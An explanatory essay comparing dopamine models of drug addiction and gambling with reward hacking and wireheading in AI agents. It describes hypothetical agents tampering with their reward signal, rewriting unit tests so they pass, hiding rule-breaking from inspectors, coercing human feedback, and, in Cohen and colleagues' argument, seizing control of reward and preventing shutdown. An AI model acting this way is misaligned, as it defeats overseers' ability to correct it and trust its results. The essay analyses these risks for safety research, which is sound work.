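Redish used the two effects to explain how drug use changes over time. People start because the drug is rewarding, which is the effect of R, and the gradual effect of D later makes them compulsive users. In the simulations, agents with more experience of the drug chose it more often over a competing reward. They could still choose the competing reward if it was large enough, which may be why programmes that pay people to stay off drugs have some success. Higher costs also reduced the agents' drug-taking, but only about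 half as steeply as they reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated drug exposure. In another version of the model, each dose made all rewards and surges 1% less effective. Values then stayed finite, and the agents behaved much as before. So the idea that addiction distorts values doesn't depend on values growing without limit.

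Both forms of reward hacking appear in this model. The drug interferes with learning, which is direct tampering. The resulting value function rates the drug at 3, although a dose brings a reward of only 1. The agent may then turn down a competing reward of 2, which is reward-model exploitation. Plan B differs because, after enough practice, the robot correctly predicts that typing will bring a 10, and its evaluator is wrong only about what the designers wanted.

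The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addicts are rational. In their theory, users maximise value over time but discount the distant benefits of quitting. Redish's agents are irrational by their own standards, because they give up larger rewards for smaller ones. His theory, unlike theirs, predicts that users become steadily less sensitive to the price of a drug as they use it more.

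### Testing the model with cues

Redish's model also predicts two surges of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug. The surge at a juice reward disappears once a cue predicts the juice, but cocaine should keep producing its own surge. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already found both surges in rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Brandon Aragona and colleagues later found the cue surge in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region important for reward learning, and the drug surge in its shell, whereas the model has a single error signal. The review *Disordered gambling* reports that tests in people have given less clear results.

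A phenomenon called blocking provides a stricter test. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the same food. The light already predicts the food, so the prediction error is 0 and the animal learns little about the tone. If a drug always adds a prediction error, blocking should fail and the animal should learn about the tone.

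The first results contradicted the model. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that rats showed blocking with cocaine. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* describes a later test with 134 male rats, which received either food or nicotine. The rats had ten daily sessions with one cue, then four more with that cue and a new one together. The researchers then measured how readily the rats pressed a lever to see the new cue. With food, the score was 0.59 for rats that should have shown blocking and 0.69 for the comparison rats, a significant difference. With nicotine, the difference was not significant.

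The failure to find blocking seems to have come from a minority of the rats. In Redish's later account of the experiment, all the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, except those that responded strongly to the drug. Redish concludes that the model may describe only the minority of drug users who become addicted. The nicotine result supports this, but restricting the model in this way makes it harder to refute, since a failed prediction can mean that the experimenters tested rats outside that minority.

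Another experiment tested whether further use always raises a drug's value. Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine. They then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, the remaining lever should keep gaining value, because even a small dose adds a positive error. The rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction.

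The model also mispredicts the effect of punishment. If a dose comes with a shock worth −5, the ordinary error is far below zero, but the total error is still D, so the agent learns nothing from the shock. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that animals become insensitive to such harm only after long use. The paper's model separates abstract decisions, such as whether to seek the drug, from low-level habits. Early punishment gives the abstract decision a negative value, so the agent stops before the habit becomes strong.

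The same idea could explain why people keep taking a drug they say they want to give up. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) attributes this to drugs inflating the values used by habits while the user's abstract judgement of the drug stays low. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) makes a different change to Redish's model, in which long exposure raises the level that a reward must exceed to count as good. The revised model accounts for the effects of punishment and for blocking with cocaine. These later models keep the idea that a drug distorts learned values but drop the assumption that every dose must raise them.

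### Cocaine or sweet water

If cocaine inflates learned values, heavy users should prefer it to other rewards. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* by letting rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats tried each lever twice before choosing, so they knew what both offered. About 94% preferred the sweet water.

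Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference:

- They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions.
- They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, although cocaine took only about 6 seconds to act.
- They gave 11 rats access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. The rats' intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day, but after ten days of choices none of them preferred cocaine.

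A large enough alternative reward can beat the drug in Redish's model too, so the rats' preference for sweet water doesn't by itself contradict the model. The heavy users' choices are harder to reconcile with it, because their learned value for cocaine should have grown with every dose, yet they chose sweet water as readily as rats that had never had cocaine.

Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, found that how much rats appeared to value cocaine relative to sweet water depended on the test. They made 29 rats press a lever more and more times for each reward until the rats gave up. The rats kept going about twice as far for cocaine as for sweet water. When the same rats had to choose between the two, only five preferred cocaine.

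Redish thinks the most logical explanation of such contradictions is that two decision systems value cocaine differently. A habit system stores how good it has been to press a lever, while a planning system predicts what pressing will bring and then judges that outcome. Experimenters can tell the two apart by pairing cheese with nausea after a rat has learned to press a lever for it. A rat that plans will stop pressing, while a rat that acts from habit will continue. On Redish's view, steady pressing for cocaine comes mainly from habit, and the choice between levers mainly from planning.

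Cantin and colleagues found direct evidence for a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, so each dose makes a rat more active and helps it press the lever for the next one. The researchers repeated the test with another 23 rats and made them wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for the stimulation to pass. These rats worked no harder for cocaine than for sweet water, and still preferred sweet water when given a choice. In a further test, 12 rats that had each taken about 1,300 doses of cocaine pressed the sweet-water lever more than the cocaine lever when neither delivered anything. Much of the apparent conflict between habit and planning may therefore have come from the drug's effect on activity.

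The preference for sweetness has a limit. Rats in the study by Cantin and colleagues became indifferent when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. In *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025) kept cocaine at three presses while raising the requirement for a sugar pellet from 1 press to 50 within a session. Rats mostly took sugar at first and switched to cocaine as sugar required more presses, and they took more cocaine when the dose was higher. When Nowak and colleagues stopped delivering cocaine or paired it with an unpleasant noise, male rats moved back towards sugar but female rats did not.

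A minority of rats behave more like the addicted agents in Redish's simulations. Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of their own experiments and found that fewer than 15% of the heaviest users preferred cocaine, even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. They think this matches human experience, in which most people who try cocaine don't become addicted. Redish notes that the rats that choose cocaine are also the ones that will cross an electrified floor to reach it. The experiments suggest that tampering with dopamine can badly distort the evaluator, but that in most rats the distortion isn't strong enough to outweigh a good alternative.

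### Knowing about a drug and having taken it

Some alignment researchers cite cocaine as evidence that a planner won't tamper with its reward signal just because it knows that tampering would bring a large reward. Someone who has never taken cocaine may know that it blocks the dopamine transporter and produces intense feelings, yet have no desire to take it. The researchers argue that the brain judges a plan by the values it has already learned, and that those values change a great deal after direct experience but hardly at all after reading about someone else's, which is why people become addicted only after using the drug.

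The person's world model correctly predicts a large release of dopamine, but their evaluator scores that future near 0. The same is true of the cleaning robot and plan B before the robot has ever touched the terminal. The person's two predictions can disagree indefinitely because nothing forces the evaluator's score to match the reward implied by the world model.

Evidence from brain scans fits the argument. According to *Prelude to Passion*, drug paraphernalia and other signs of cocaine activate the reward circuits of cocaine users, who have learned what those signs predict, but not those of people who have never used cocaine. This is limited support, because a glass pipe may mean nothing to someone who has never seen one used. The argument depends on the case of a person who fully understands what the drug would do and still doesn't want it.

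People can take a drug for the first time without valuing its effect on dopamine. Redish gives the example of a teenager who starts smoking because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive to girls. He already values being attractive, and the mistake is in his world model. One mistaken plan can lead to the first dose, after which the drug begins to change his values and the protection described by the cocaine argument ends.

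Hibbard gives a different reason for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. His world model predicts that addiction would change his motives, and he would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and other people close to him. He values those things now, so he judges that future to be bad. An observation-utility agent reasons this way about a plan to alter its own reward.

Hibbard's explanation could also account for a former user who knows exactly how methamphetamine feels and still rejects it, as long as the drug hasn't already distorted the values they use to judge it. The explanation does require the person to predict the consequences and give them enough weight when choosing.

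People often fail to give them that weight because of how they discount the future. Redish describes a typical pattern in which a reward's value is proportional to 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. Suppose a cigarette is worth 1, and the benefit of refusing it is worth 3 but arrives five days later. If k is 1 per day, then ten days before the choice the person values the benefit at 0.19 and the cigarette at 0.09. When the choice comes, the cigarette is worth 1 and the benefit 0.5, so the person smokes, although neither the facts nor their basic preferences have changed.

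If inexperience protects an artificial planner from tampering, one accidental success could be enough to start the process. If its present values protect it, its evaluator must already assign value to something that tampering would damage, and its planning method must give weight to later damage. Neither argument shows what the evaluator would learn after the planner had tampered.

### Wanting without liking

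An addict may want a drug intensely but get little pleasure from it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied this difference in rats, whose faces show recognisable pleasure or disgust at different tastes. Changing the rats' dopamine levels changed their willingness to seek a reward but not their expressions. Changing the brain's opioid signals did alter the expressions. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine affects "wanting", the motivation to seek a reward, separately from "liking", the pleasure the reward gives.

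Redish compares the value function to wanting, because values guide decisions. In this account, dopamine carries the error from which the brain learns what to want, rather than directly encoding wanting.

Wanting a drug without liking it resembles reward-model exploitation, but in Redish's model it is tampering that creates and maintains the desire. In both cases the evaluator gives a plan a high score and the result falls short, as when the robot parks under the skylight and scores 0. The robot's low score produces a negative prediction error, and after two visits it goes back to cleaning. The drug prevents this correction in an addict by supplying a positive error of its own.

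A pure case of exploiting a learned reward model would need an error that arises without any interference, and overeating may be one. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines the reward of food as how much closer it brings the body to its ideal state. The brain can't measure this while the animal is eating, so it estimates the benefit partly from taste. Suppose the body is 5 units short of energy and a drink sweetened with saccharin tastes as if it will supply all 5. The estimated reward is 5, although the drink supplies no energy.

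Keramati and Gutkin suggest that such errors help explain why people overeat when rich food is freely available. Lenoir and colleagues speculate that sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce and now respond excessively to modern diets. But the brain receives the taste-based reward every time, so experience confirms the high score. The drink is therefore more like the boat race, where the agent collected points without finishing, than the skylight, where the signal was 0.

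Gambling is closer to the skylight example because the losses are real and the gambler experiences them. Redish and colleagues proposed in 2007 that these losses don't correct the gambler's expectations because people learn from wins and losses in different ways. A win raises the value the gambler assigns to the situation, while a loss leads the gambler to decide that this was a different situation, so the value learned from the win survives. The model also helps explain why problem gamblers have often had a large win in the past and why they explain their losses away.

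The robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it predicts a score of 3 under the skylight and receives 0 on a cloudy afternoon. It could lower its prediction for all skylights, or it could create a new category for cloudy skylights and lower only that prediction. In the second case, it will return on the next sunny day. If it receives another 0, it may attribute that to the time of day. Its evaluator's predictions can stay too high without any tampering, as long as the robot keeps treating low scores as exceptions.

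Gambling is still an imperfect example, because some people enjoy it and may accept losing money for that enjoyment. It also shows that people can become addicted without a drug. *Disordered gambling* presents this as a problem for Redish's 2004 model, in which drugs are uniquely able to cause addiction because they raise dopamine directly. Redish now treats addiction as a symptom that many failures of decision-making can produce, including distorted values, mistaken expectations and steep discounting of future rewards.

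### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Drug users don't behave like a robot that maximises the score in the terminal, which would type the largest number it could, as often as that helped. Several models of cocaine use assume that rats try to keep the drug at a particular level in the body and press the lever when it drops too low. This explains why the rate of pressing changes with the size of each dose. It doesn't explain everything, since intake can rise over weeks when rats have long access to the drug.

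The usual comparison also treats dopamine as a signal from a habit system that learns only from past events. Recordings from animals running towards a known reward have raised doubts about this. Dopamine often rises steadily as the animals approach, even after they have mastered the task, when an ordinary prediction error should have disappeared.

Some neuroscientists now explain the climb by giving the planning system a part in the error. In their model, the brain compares its habitual value for the present state with a mixture of planned and habitual values for the next one:

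δ = r + γ[kV_plan(next) + (1 − k)V_habit(next)] − V_habit(current)

Here k is the weight given to planning, which is 0.5 in the simulations. Suppose a mouse has just learned that food is at the end of a track. Its planning system values the last three places at 0.64, 0.8 and 1, while its habitual values are still 0. With a discount factor of 0.8, the errors on entering those places are about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.40. The errors grow as the mouse nears the food, and each one raises a habitual value. They disappear once the habitual values match the planned ones.

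Experiments fit this pattern quite well. The climb in dopamine appears soon after mice first find a reward in a new place, fades slowly with long training, and returns when the experimenters move the rewards. When experimenters suddenly moved mice to another point on a virtual track, the dopamine response depended on how much the value had changed, as a prediction error would. This is evidence against one of the other explanations, that dopamine signals value itself.

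This could weaken the cocaine argument, which assumes that knowledge alone hardly changes the values that guide a person's choices. If planned values help train habitual ones, a person might begin to want something before ever receiving it. But the recordings don't show this happening with facts learned second-hand. The mice had already collected the reward at the end of the track, and in the model the climb is absent on the first run, before the planning system has learned that the reward is there.

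## Can a learned reward model come to value the reward signal itself?

A learned reward model can come to value the reward signal itself. A planner that at first only exploits errors in its reward model may later tamper with its reward signal, and if the agent is still learning, one successful instance of tampering can be enough to cause this change. Researchers disagree about whether a planner would tamper on purpose before it had ever done so by accident.

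### What experience teaches

The cleaning robot went back to work after two visits to the skylight brought less reward than it expected, but it came to prefer typing to cleaning after a single 10 was entered at the terminal. Continued learning therefore corrects the errors a robot exploits and reinforces tampering. If the designers switch learning off, the robot keeps its mistake about the skylight, but an accident at the terminal has no lasting effect.

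The faster the robot learns, the sooner an accident matters. Suppose that on each run it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bumping the keyboard and entering a 10. The chance of at least one such accident is 63% over 1,000 runs and 95% over 3,000. At a learning rate of 0.5, one accident is enough to make the robot predict more than 0.9 for typing. At a rate of 0.01, it takes ten accidents, or about 10,000 runs.

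Exploitation can make these accidents more likely, because errors in the evaluator lead the robot to unfamiliar places. For example, an evaluator that overrates bright images might send the robot to the terminal's glowing screen, where it accidentally hits the keyboard. Experience would soon have corrected the error about brightness, but the robot instead learns, correctly, that typing brings reward.

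The change can also be gradual. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes an agent that sometimes breaks a rule without getting caught, at first only in borderline cases. It benefits each time, so its evaluator comes to rate undetected rule-breaking more highly. The office robot might sweep some dirt under a rug and get a 1, then learn to move the rug over the worst spots, and later to block the inspector's view, with each step going only slightly beyond what was already rewarded.

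Experience can't correct a mistake that destroys the agent, or one about a situation the agent never enters. An agent that understands how it learns may deliberately avoid some situations, as people avoid a first cigarette because they don't want to become addicted. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". It could keep the robot away from the terminal, but it could also lead an agent with a bad evaluator to avoid whatever would correct the evaluator.

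### The argument that a capable planner will run a test

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent won't need an accident to come to value the reward signal itself. Its thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

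Two theories explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The "distal" theory is that the reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal" theory is that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal theory predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal theory predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the distal theory.

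The agent learns about its reward only through the camera, so no test can have the opposite result. If the agent supposes that the designers wanted the reward signal itself, rather than what it stood for, "no observation can refute that", as Cohen and colleagues put it.

The argument has six premises, most of which Cohen explains in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

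1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays to find out what scores.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
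3. The agent has no strong built-in bias towards the distal theory. Cohen thinks a chess program would have one, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer. An agent that works among cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so the proximal theory adds little.
4. The test is cheap.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, the agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Here that means lasting control of its reward.
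6. An advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent would run the test, and the last two imply that doing so would end in disaster. An agent that held up cards in the office would soon be switched off, so it would do better to prevent anyone from interfering. Even if its chance of missing full reward were already only one in a million, it would still try to reduce that chance to one in ten million.

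A simple calculation shows why the test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the proximal theory unlikely. Let q be the probability it gives to that theory, N the number of rounds still to come, r̄ its average reward for honest work and c the reward it gives up by testing. Tampering pays 1 per round, so the test is worthwhile when roughly

q × N × (1 − r̄) > c

Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per round and the agent gives up one round's reward to run the test. With 10,000 rounds left, it should run the test if q is above about 0.09%. In Ring and Orseau's comparison, an agent with the same average reward had to be 91% sure that the delusion box worked, because it had to choose between always using the box and never using it. A one-round trial lowers the threshold about a thousandfold. With only five rounds left, no value of q would justify the test.

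One of the interviewers suggests that the designers run the test themselves during training, holding up a sheet of paper a few times and telling the agent that it doesn't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some way to mark those rewards as wrong, such as pressing a button. The agent could then, he says, keep the proximal theory with a small change: the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Further exceptions would make the theory more complicated, and Cohen leaves open whether an agent would eventually stop considering it.

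### Where critics reject the argument

Most critics accept that an advanced agent would think of the proximal theory, but deny that it would therefore act on that theory. The agent might use its present values to judge a plan to tamper with the reward signal, as Hibbard does when he rejects methamphetamine.

Defenders of the argument reply that an agent that does well in new video games must be able to find out what brings reward and then pursue it. Once that strategy works in games, they argue, the agent has reason to try it elsewhere. This is a good point about an agent that has to learn new jobs from a few scores. But in most games the agent can't reach the memory that stores the score, so it can succeed by learning that coins are good, without distinguishing the coins from the score.

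The argument also assumes that the agent chooses plans by the reward it predicts. But *Reward Function Design* points out that a planner with a learned evaluator generally uses that evaluator to judge complex plans. If the evaluator has learned to value a better world, it may give a score of zero to a plan to put a card in front of a camera, even though the world model predicts a reward of 1.

A drive to explore could fill this gap. If the designers reward curiosity, the agent may hold up the card because it doesn't know what will happen. It would receive a 1, and its evaluator would change. So the argument applies directly to agents that forecast the signal, and to other planners only if something else makes them run the test.

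Cohen has constructed an agent that doesn't explore in this way, and so rejects the second premise for at least one design. But Cohen still expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do explore this way.

### Which concept gets the credit?

Whether an evaluator comes to value the reward signal without any tampering depends on how learning assigns credit. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests that when a reward is higher than predicted, the learning algorithm raises the value of whatever concepts are active in the world model at that moment. Those can include the concept of the reward signal only if the agent knows that it has a reward signal.

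Timing is one of three things that affect how much credit the signal gets. If credit goes mainly to events slightly before the reward, the clean floor is more likely to get it than the signal, which arrives last.

Built-in bias might also keep the model from valuing the reward signal. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before illness, but they don't easily learn the reverse pairings. An artificial agent might similarly favour simple sensory features over abstract ideas such as "the value in my reward register". This bias would help less in the office, where the number on the terminal's screen is as visible as the floor.

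The third factor is which concept was learned first. A child learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. By then candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error is left to give the signals value, as in the blocking effect from the animal experiments.

We can see how much the order matters by giving the robot a very simple evaluator:

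score = w₁ × (1 if the floor is clean, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (number in the terminal)

After each run, the learning algorithm adjusts the weight of every feature that was present, in proportion to the prediction error. The robot has always cleaned the floor and has never touched the terminal. The results below are averages for a learning rate of 0.1.

| What the robot has experienced | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for typing 10 and not cleaning |
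|---|---|---|---|
| It learned about floors first, and the scores were always right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It knew about floors and the terminal from the start, and the scores were always right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| It learned about floors first, but the person wrongly typed 0 once in ten runs; about 140 runs after it noticed the terminal | 0.47 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The same, after many more runs | 0 | 1 | 10 |

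In the first row, the older concept protects the robot completely. In the second, the credit is split between the two concepts, so the robot will type 10 even though it has never tried it. This is a problem for designers who start with a world model that has already learned about computers, a practice Cohen expects to be common.

In the last two rows, the person's mistakes gradually remove the protection. A clean floor predicts the signal 90% of the time, but the number in the terminal predicts it every time, so the credit moves to the number. Typing 10 overtakes cleaning after about 16 runs. The example assumes that the number appears in the evaluator's imagined futures and that the evaluator extrapolates from 1 to 10. It also ignores timing, which would slow the shift. But human scorers make mistakes, so we shouldn't expect the first good concept to keep all the credit indefinitely.

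Even given these factors, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* concludes only that a robot with a remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote, and it advises against building such a robot.

### Weak and strong wireheading drives

The same post distinguishes agents with a weak wireheading drive, which want a higher reward signal, other things being equal, from agents with a strong one, which care about nothing else. Most people seem to have at most a weak drive, since they like to feel good but also care about other things.

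On this account a weak drive is quite likely, because the agent will probably be thinking about the signal at least some of the times it receives an unexpected reward. A strong drive is less likely, because food, friends or clean floors will usually have received some credit too. The robot with equal weights has a weak drive, while the one in the last row of the table, which no longer values clean floors at all, has a strong one.

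Even a weak drive toward the reward signal can lead an agent to tamper, because the outcome also depends on how much extra signal the agent can get. With equal weights on the floor and the score, the robot predicts a reward of 1 for cleaning the floor and receiving an honest score, and 5 for leaving the floor dirty and typing in a 10. If the terminal accepted no number above 1, tampering would bring only 0.5 and the robot would clean.

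An agent's other values can keep it from acting on a weak drive. *Reward button alignment* considers making an agent want only to have its reward button pressed. A commenter objects that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them. The reply is that those people have many other drives, and that designers who wanted the button to be the agent's only goal would first have to remove its other drives. Designers who don't want the agent to pursue the button therefore have reason to make sure it values other things strongly.

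### An evaluator that matches the reward too well

The evaluator starts out random and becomes useful only through training, so designers need it to match the reward signal fairly closely. But an evaluator that predicted the signal perfectly in every situation would give tampering a high score. Designers therefore want it to match the signal well on ordinary plans but poorly on plans that affect the terminal.

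*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a planning agent with two learning processes, one that updates its knowledge of the world and one that updates its desires. The longer both run, the better the agent's desires fit the reward function, including in cases the designers overlooked. If human feedback is part of the reward, for instance, the agent may learn to force people to give good feedback. In *Self-dialogue*, a pessimist expects training to end with an agent that wants either the reward itself or control over the people who give it.

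The designers could stop updating the agent's desires at the right moment while it continues to learn facts. In the table's third example, they would have to do this within about 16 runs of the robot noticing the terminal. In the second example there is no good moment, because the terminal gets as much credit as the floor from the first run.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubts that an agent generally learns the intended desire first. Suppose people show annoyance whenever they catch an agent misleading them. "Don't get caught misleading people" fits that feedback more directly than "don't mislead people", so the agent may learn the worse rule from the start. Stopping early would then preserve it.

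Stopping also preserves any remaining errors, such as the robot's liking for skylights. Which desires survive may depend on the order of the agent's experiences, or even the random numbers used to start its training. According to the post, a more serious problem is that the agent's concepts may not fit situations that arise later. Suppose the office gets a floor with a pattern that looks like mud. A person could decide whether it counts as clean, but a robot that no longer learns from scores has only its old idea of "clean" and might scrub the pattern for hours.

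### The button and the wire

In 2025, two people argued about how far along the chain of causes an agent's desires will reach. They were discussing *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post about future agents that would resemble MuZero more than language models.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. One participant expected the agent to want the button pressed and to seize control of the button if possible, but not necessarily to want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it. Button presses had come before each reward, so the agent had learned to value them.

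The other participant thought this balance was too delicate, because each increase in intelligence would move the agent's desires closer to the signal. A very simple agent would be satisfied with videos of someone pressing the button, because they look the same as the real thing. A cleverer agent would want the actual button pressed. An even cleverer agent would realise that the button matters only because it is wired to the agent's own reward circuit.

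The reply distinguishes the video from the wire. An agent that is still learning will lose interest in the video after watching it and receiving no reward. Shorting the wire wouldn't disappoint the agent in the same way. But even if the agent understands exactly what the wire does, it judges the plan by the values it has before shorting it. By those values the plan is a bad one, because it would leave the button unpressed and make the agent stop caring about the button. If the agent did short the wire once, though, it would want to do it again.

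Both participants therefore accepted that an agent that has tried wireheading will find it hard to stop. They disagreed about whether understanding wireheading would be enough to make an agent try it. The cocaine example suggests that it need not be, since people can understand a drug's effects without wanting the drug. The sceptic answered that evolution shaped people's attachment to the real world, so their resistance to drugs is weak evidence about an agent that learns everything from its own rewards. The other participant replied that evolution works partly through the reward system, for instance by making heights frightening.

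The sceptic's answer has some force, because nobody has an example of a highly intelligent agent whose values all came from reward during its own lifetime. But it doesn't show that intelligence by itself makes an agent want the wire. For that to happen, the agent's new knowledge would have to change its evaluator, and knowing about a wire changes only its world model.

Even the more hopeful side of this exchange predicts direct reward tampering. An agent that seizes the button and presses it all day changes its reward signal without doing the task, whether or not it touches the wire. In the office example, the terminal plays the same role as the button. The argument about the wire helps the designers only if the robot has learned to value something earlier in the chain, such as the clean floor.

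### Do better planners pursue reward more closely?

A cognitive neuroscientist who has studied dopamine and human decisions thinks that sufficiently capable planners will pursue reward itself. People seem to be a counterexample. They sacrifice themselves for others, and many would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that replaces real life with a simulation full of rewarding experiences.

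This neuroscientist thinks people do try to maximise reward but are bad at it. They imagine a few striking outcomes of a decision and roughly average how rewarding each one seems. The thought of abandoning their family is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs all the pleasures the machine would provide. A more rational planner would add up all the rewards properly and be more likely to get into the machine.

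This explains the refusals, but so does a simpler account: people care about their families and judge the machine by how it affects them. A planner can also become much better at predicting consequences and adding up scores while its evaluator stays the same. The robot would then find faster ways to clean floors but still give typing a 0. Greater ability leads to tampering only if it also makes the evaluator better at predicting the signal in situations the agent has never experienced.

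A learned reward model might come to value the reward signal itself in some designs. If an evaluator could infer that a plan puts a 10 in the terminal, and that the reward is whatever number the terminal shows, it would score the plan at 10 without any experience of it. The neuroscientist accepts that some systems will pursue reward and others won't, but doesn't see how to test the claim in people. It should be easier to test in machines. Researchers could let a planner watch numbers change in a terminal, without ever rewarding it for a number it had typed, and then see whether it tries to type one.

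## Do language-model agents interfere with the reward signal itself?

Language-model agents sometimes interfere with their reward signal, mainly when their training gives them easy access to the code that computes it. But much of the cheating counted in recent tests doesn't involve tampering with the signal. An agent can also tamper out of habit rather than to get reward, and researchers have only recently begun to measure directly whether agents have reward as a goal.

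### Agents without a separate evaluator

A language-model agent writes text, including commands that a computer runs, then reads the results and continues. Developers first train the underlying model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm uses this score, called the reward signal, to adjust the model. The grader may be a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) or another model trained on human judgments.

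Developers often use policy-gradient algorithms for this. In simplified form, the update is

change to the model = α × (r − b) × (the direction that makes this attempt more likely)

As before, r is the reward signal and α is the learning rate. The term b is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. Training makes attempts more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it.

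A model trained this way usually has no separate reward model or value function to score plans while it works, but best-of-n sampling and beam search add an outside evaluator. Without one, the agent has no equivalent of step 3 in the office robot's loop and can't exploit an evaluator's errors as a planner does, unless training has built something like an evaluator inside the network.

A language-model agent can learn to tamper with its reward signal. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 when its program passes the unit tests, and it can edit the file that contains the tests. The agent can fix the program, write one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or rewrite the tests so that they always pass. The second option games the task, and the third is direct reward tampering. All three earn a reward of 1, so the training algorithm reinforces whichever one the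 agent tries.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward doesn't generally become the goal of an agent trained this way. Suppose you eat pizza with friends and enjoy it. The reward in your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if you were having them. If you went because you expected the pizza to be rewarding, you would become slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward, and Turner accepts that this could lead to wireheading.

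Turner argues that if an agent puts trash away in a blue room, we have no more reason to expect it to think about reward early in training than about the blue walls. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent's actions affect its reward but not the color of the walls. An agent that thinks about what earns reward can therefore score better.

Another argument that agents learn to seek reward is that training selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner replies that evolution selected for organisms that passed on their genes, yet it produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects just as strongly as agents that seek reward.

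Researchers have also proved that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks these proofs have little bearing on real agents, because the proofs' conditions don't hold outside simple settings. If they did, a learning algorithm could lead you to travel across the world to take cocaine even if you had never tried it.

Turner makes two qualifications that matter for language models. Training on many kinds of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since those thoughts help with every task and not just one kind, such as mazes. Turner also hadn't yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about graders and unit tests, so it can produce thoughts about them as soon as reinforcement learning begins.

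One critic replies that the argument still fails when limited to policy-gradient training, because such training can produce a network that itself plans for reward. In the critic's example, the same policy-gradient algorithm trains two networks to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward.

The first network receives no input, so it can learn only a fixed preference. The left lever gives a reward, and the network learns to pull it. If the trainers stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling left. Further training corrects it only slowly. With a baseline of 0, a reward of 0 doesn't change the network, so one that pulls left 99% of the time will take about 100 pulls, on average, to try the right lever and get a reward it can learn from.

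The second network is recurrent, so it has a memory, and it receives a record of its past rewards. Because it has learned how to work out which lever gives rewards, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after the swap and then abruptly switches, even though nobody is training it any more.

A simple calculation shows where a number like five might come from. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network starts with odds of 1 to 999 that someone has just swapped them. A reward of 0 from the left lever is four times as likely after a swap as before one, so each 0 multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 256 to 999 after four zeros and 1,024 to 999 after five, at which point it makes sense to switch.

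The training algorithm doesn't plan, but the recurrent network behaves as if it had a model of the levers and chose the one with the higher expected reward. Training has to produce this planning, whereas AlphaZero's designers built its search in. The critic compares this to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can. This comparison is compatible with Turner's use of evolution, because selection can produce a planner whose goal is not what it was selected for.

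We can't tell from the lever choices which goal the recurrent network has, because getting reward is the whole task. A network whose goal is to get the reward and one whose goal is to find the good lever would make the same choices. To tell them apart, we would need something like a third lever that gives no reward but changes the network's record to show a 1.

### Several motives that look alike in training

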